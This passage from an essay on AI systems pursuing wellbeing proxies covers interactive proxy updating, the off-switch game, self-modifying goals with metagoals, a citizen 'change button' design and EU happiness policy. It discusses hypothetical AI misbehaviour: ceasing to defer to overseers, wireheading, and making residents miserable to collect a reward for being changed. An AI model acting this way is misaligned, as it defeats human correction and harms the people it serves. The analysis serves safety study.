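|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Revenue and wellbeing | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
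| Quality and wellbeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Updating the proxy three times brings the feed to the best possible total, whereas a fixed proxy of revenue and quality leaves it at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, this updating method always approaches the best state if returns diminish in the right way.

They also prove a weaker result for a system that may reduce the attributes outside its proxy. Each round still improves people's lives if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. The condition about waste is essential because a system that destroyed much community wellbeing for a little revenue would do harm from the start, and the best policy would be to switch it off immediately. Both results also assume that the system doesn't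 prevent people from changing its proxy.

Neth objects that designers would have to know how much every attribute matters in every situation, and that if they could measure this, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding method, "chill optimization", in which designers build the best proxy they can and let the system pursue it until life starts getting worse. They then stop the system, improve the proxy and start again. This requires them to know only whether things are getting better or worse, although he admits that even this can be hard to tell when effects take years to appear or when changes have other causes.

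Chill optimisation is a sensible precaution against decline, but it could miss stagnation entirely. Under the assistant, life in the town stays much the same while better states go untried, and because it isn't getting worse, the council gets no signal to stop. The rule could even keep the concerts going, because a council that started on the college would see residents' lives get worse in the first year of digging and might abandon it.

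### Systems that are unsure of their objective

These methods work only if the system lets people change its proxy or switch it off. A designer could give it a reason to allow this by leaving it uncertain about the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the council really wants another year of concerts, which would gain 5 points, and a 30% chance that another year would be a mistake, which would lose 5 points.

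- If it goes ahead, it can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets nothing.
- If it asks a council that knows what it wants, the council will approve the good plan and stop the bad one, so it can expect 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points.

The assistant asks because the answer contains information it lacks. If the council makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 3.5 − 5e, which is better than going ahead if e is below 30%. When the stakes are equal, the assistant should ask only if the council is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. An assistant that was 99% sure would stop deferring to a council that was wrong more than 1% of the time. A system can therefore become less deferential as it learns, even if what it has learned is wrong.

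In his earlier paper on the game, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth also argues that an AI might not defer to a person. It might place no value on learning, or might doubt that the person's answer would reveal what they prefer.

Still, this design addresses stagnation more directly than a weaker optimiser does. An assistant that thought skills might matter to residents would have a reason to tell them about the college. But it would depend on their answers, and residents who had stopped wanting a college might sincerely tell it to carry on with the concerts.

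### Systems that revise their own goals

The designs so far leave revision to people. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers an AI that rewrites its own software and goals. Goertzel doubts that unchangeable code or guardrails would constrain such a system, because it could find ways around them or persuade people to remove them. He would instead give it metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

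A goal-stability metagoal requires each change to a system's goals, measured as the distance between the old and new goals, to be less than c times the size of the previous change, where c is less than 1. If c is one half and the last change measured 8 units, the next must be under 4 and the one after that under 2. All later changes together then total less than 8. Apart from small disturbances from outside, the goals gradually stop changing, which would be a form of lock-in if they were the wrong ones.

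Moderated goal evolution instead limits the distance goals can move in any period to k. If k is 1 unit a year, the goals could move up to 100 units in a century, slowly enough for people to notice and object. The limit does not restrict the direction of change, so the goals could still get steadily worse.

Goertzel writes that the plan could fail if the metagoal has too little influence on the system, if sudden shocks overwhelm it, or if the measure of distance misses a change that matters. That measure is also a proxy. Replacing "residents' mood" with "residents' mood as recorded in the database" might look like a tiny edit, but it would give the assistant a reason to wirehead.

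He also suggests mixing the metagoals according to circumstances, so that a system that has done very badly at its goals for a long time should be more willing to change them. An assistant that had kept the town at 8.1 for years would not have this reason to reconsider its goals.

A proposal on an online forum goes further, describing an AI that loves being changed. Every citizen would have a "change button", and if enough of them, perhaps half, pressed it, the AI would step aside so that people could reprogram or replace it. On one day each year, people would also switch the AI off to check that society can manage without it.

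The annual check is a good idea whatever the AI's objective is, since a town that can't do without its assistant can't easily correct it. Rewarding the AI for being changed is riskier. Suppose the assistant receives 100 points whenever residents replace its objective. It could make them miserable enough to press the button by holding the mood score at 3 instead of 8.1 for ten days, and would lose only 51 points by doing so. An AI indifferent to being changed would have no such reason to provoke people, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working. And a contented majority might never press the button, even if the 200 seasonal workers missing from the mood score did.

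The evidence for all these designs is uneven, and none of it comes from a system pursuing a wellbeing score for real people.

| Design | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | A clear rule, but no guarantee about which acceptable option the system picks |
| Quantilisers | A proved limit on hidden harm, and mixed results on three small tasks |
| Aspiration-based agents | A proof that they meet the aspiration on average if their model of the world is right, and small worked examples |
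| Interactive updating | Proofs under strong conditions, but no tests |
| Uncertainty about the objective | A proof in a simple game with a person who knows what they want |
| Moderated goal evolution | Sketches of proofs, but no experiments |
| An AI that loves being changed | Neither proofs nor tests |

### When wellbeing changes more slowly than the system

Interactive updating requires the system to change the world slowly compared with people's ability to correct it. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite situation, in which wellbeing tends to change slowly, and life satisfaction in particular isn't expected to move much from week to week, while an AI system can adjust its behaviour continually. The town's assistant could make 365 daily adjustments between annual surveys of life satisfaction.

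A fast system therefore learns mainly from what feels good now. Someone may be glad to watch one more episode and regret it in an important meeting the next morning, but the streaming service has already counted the extra viewing as a success. Managers at a company that expects results every quarter may likewise close down a wellbeing project before it has had time to work.

van der Maden and colleagues don't expect either pace to change much, so they propose a layer of measurement in between. A streaming service could regularly ask people how their viewing affects their sleep, daily life and long-term plans, and use the answers to guide its faster measures. In the town, this might mean interviewing residents every few months about what they are learning or would like to do next.

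They also argue that designers should keep reassessing the measure with the people it affects, because both people's needs and researchers' understanding of wellbeing change. Someone who has just moved to a new city, for example, may want a busy social life at first and less of one later. A measure that was reasonable when designers chose it can therefore become a poor one even if nobody games it.

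If the survey changes often, the town can't use it to tell whether life has improved since last year. The town could reduce this problem by asking the old and new questions side by side for a while. The quality of a review also depends on who takes part. If the council invited only residents who already receive the evening survey, it would hear nothing from the seasonal workers. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to run such reviews or to turn what people say in them into large-scale metrics, and they report no trial of their approach.

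### Happiness as an aim of EU technology policy

Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute think EU policy concentrates too much on making AI less harmful, and want to add happiness as a third goal. In *Rethinking EU AI policy* (June 2026), they argued that the public already subsidises AI companies through tax breaks, public funding, looser regulation, and access to land, water, electricity and data. Under their proposal, a company seeking a subsidy would have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and governments would hold it to the prediction. Royal Society Open Science accepted the full paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), in August.

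The proposal concentrates on three things that psychologists widely regard as sources of happiness, rather than on a single mood score. These are relatedness (close ties with other people and with nature), competence (being able to do things effectively) and autonomy (acting for reasons that feel like one's own). Wachter and colleagues think AI threatens all three, through chatbots that replace human company, tools that leave people less skilled, and flattery designed to keep users online. Under this scheme, a technical college could count in favour of a plan even if it didn't improve anyone's mood, because it would make residents more competent.

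The choice of measurements would matter a great deal, because a company could raise people's sense of competence just by having its chatbot praise their work. Independent tests of what people can do without AI would help distinguish actual ability from the effect of praise. The company would also have reason to promise benefits that appear before the next subsidy review, so later reviews would help account for benefits that take longer.

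In the 2000s, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer objected to the idea that governments should maximise national happiness. They argued that once a happiness index becomes a target, governments have a reason to manipulate it and people have a reason to misreport how they feel to influence policy. They also thought that maximising an index treats citizens as sources of data and leaves too little room for them to decide, through politics, what a good life is. They wanted happiness research to inform political debate and help improve the institutions where it takes place.

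Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Oxford proposal, which calls for companies to deliver particular benefits, not for governments to maximise a national total. But the point about manipulation may apply even more strongly, because a company whose subsidy depended on survey answers might also run a chatbot that talks to many of the people answering. Governments could respond by having an independent body choose the questions and by changing them from time to time.

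Under Frey and Stutzer's approach, the town would publish the mood score as one piece of evidence among several and let residents debate and vote on the college. The assistant could help by explaining the options, as long as neither its reward nor its supplier's pay depended on the score.
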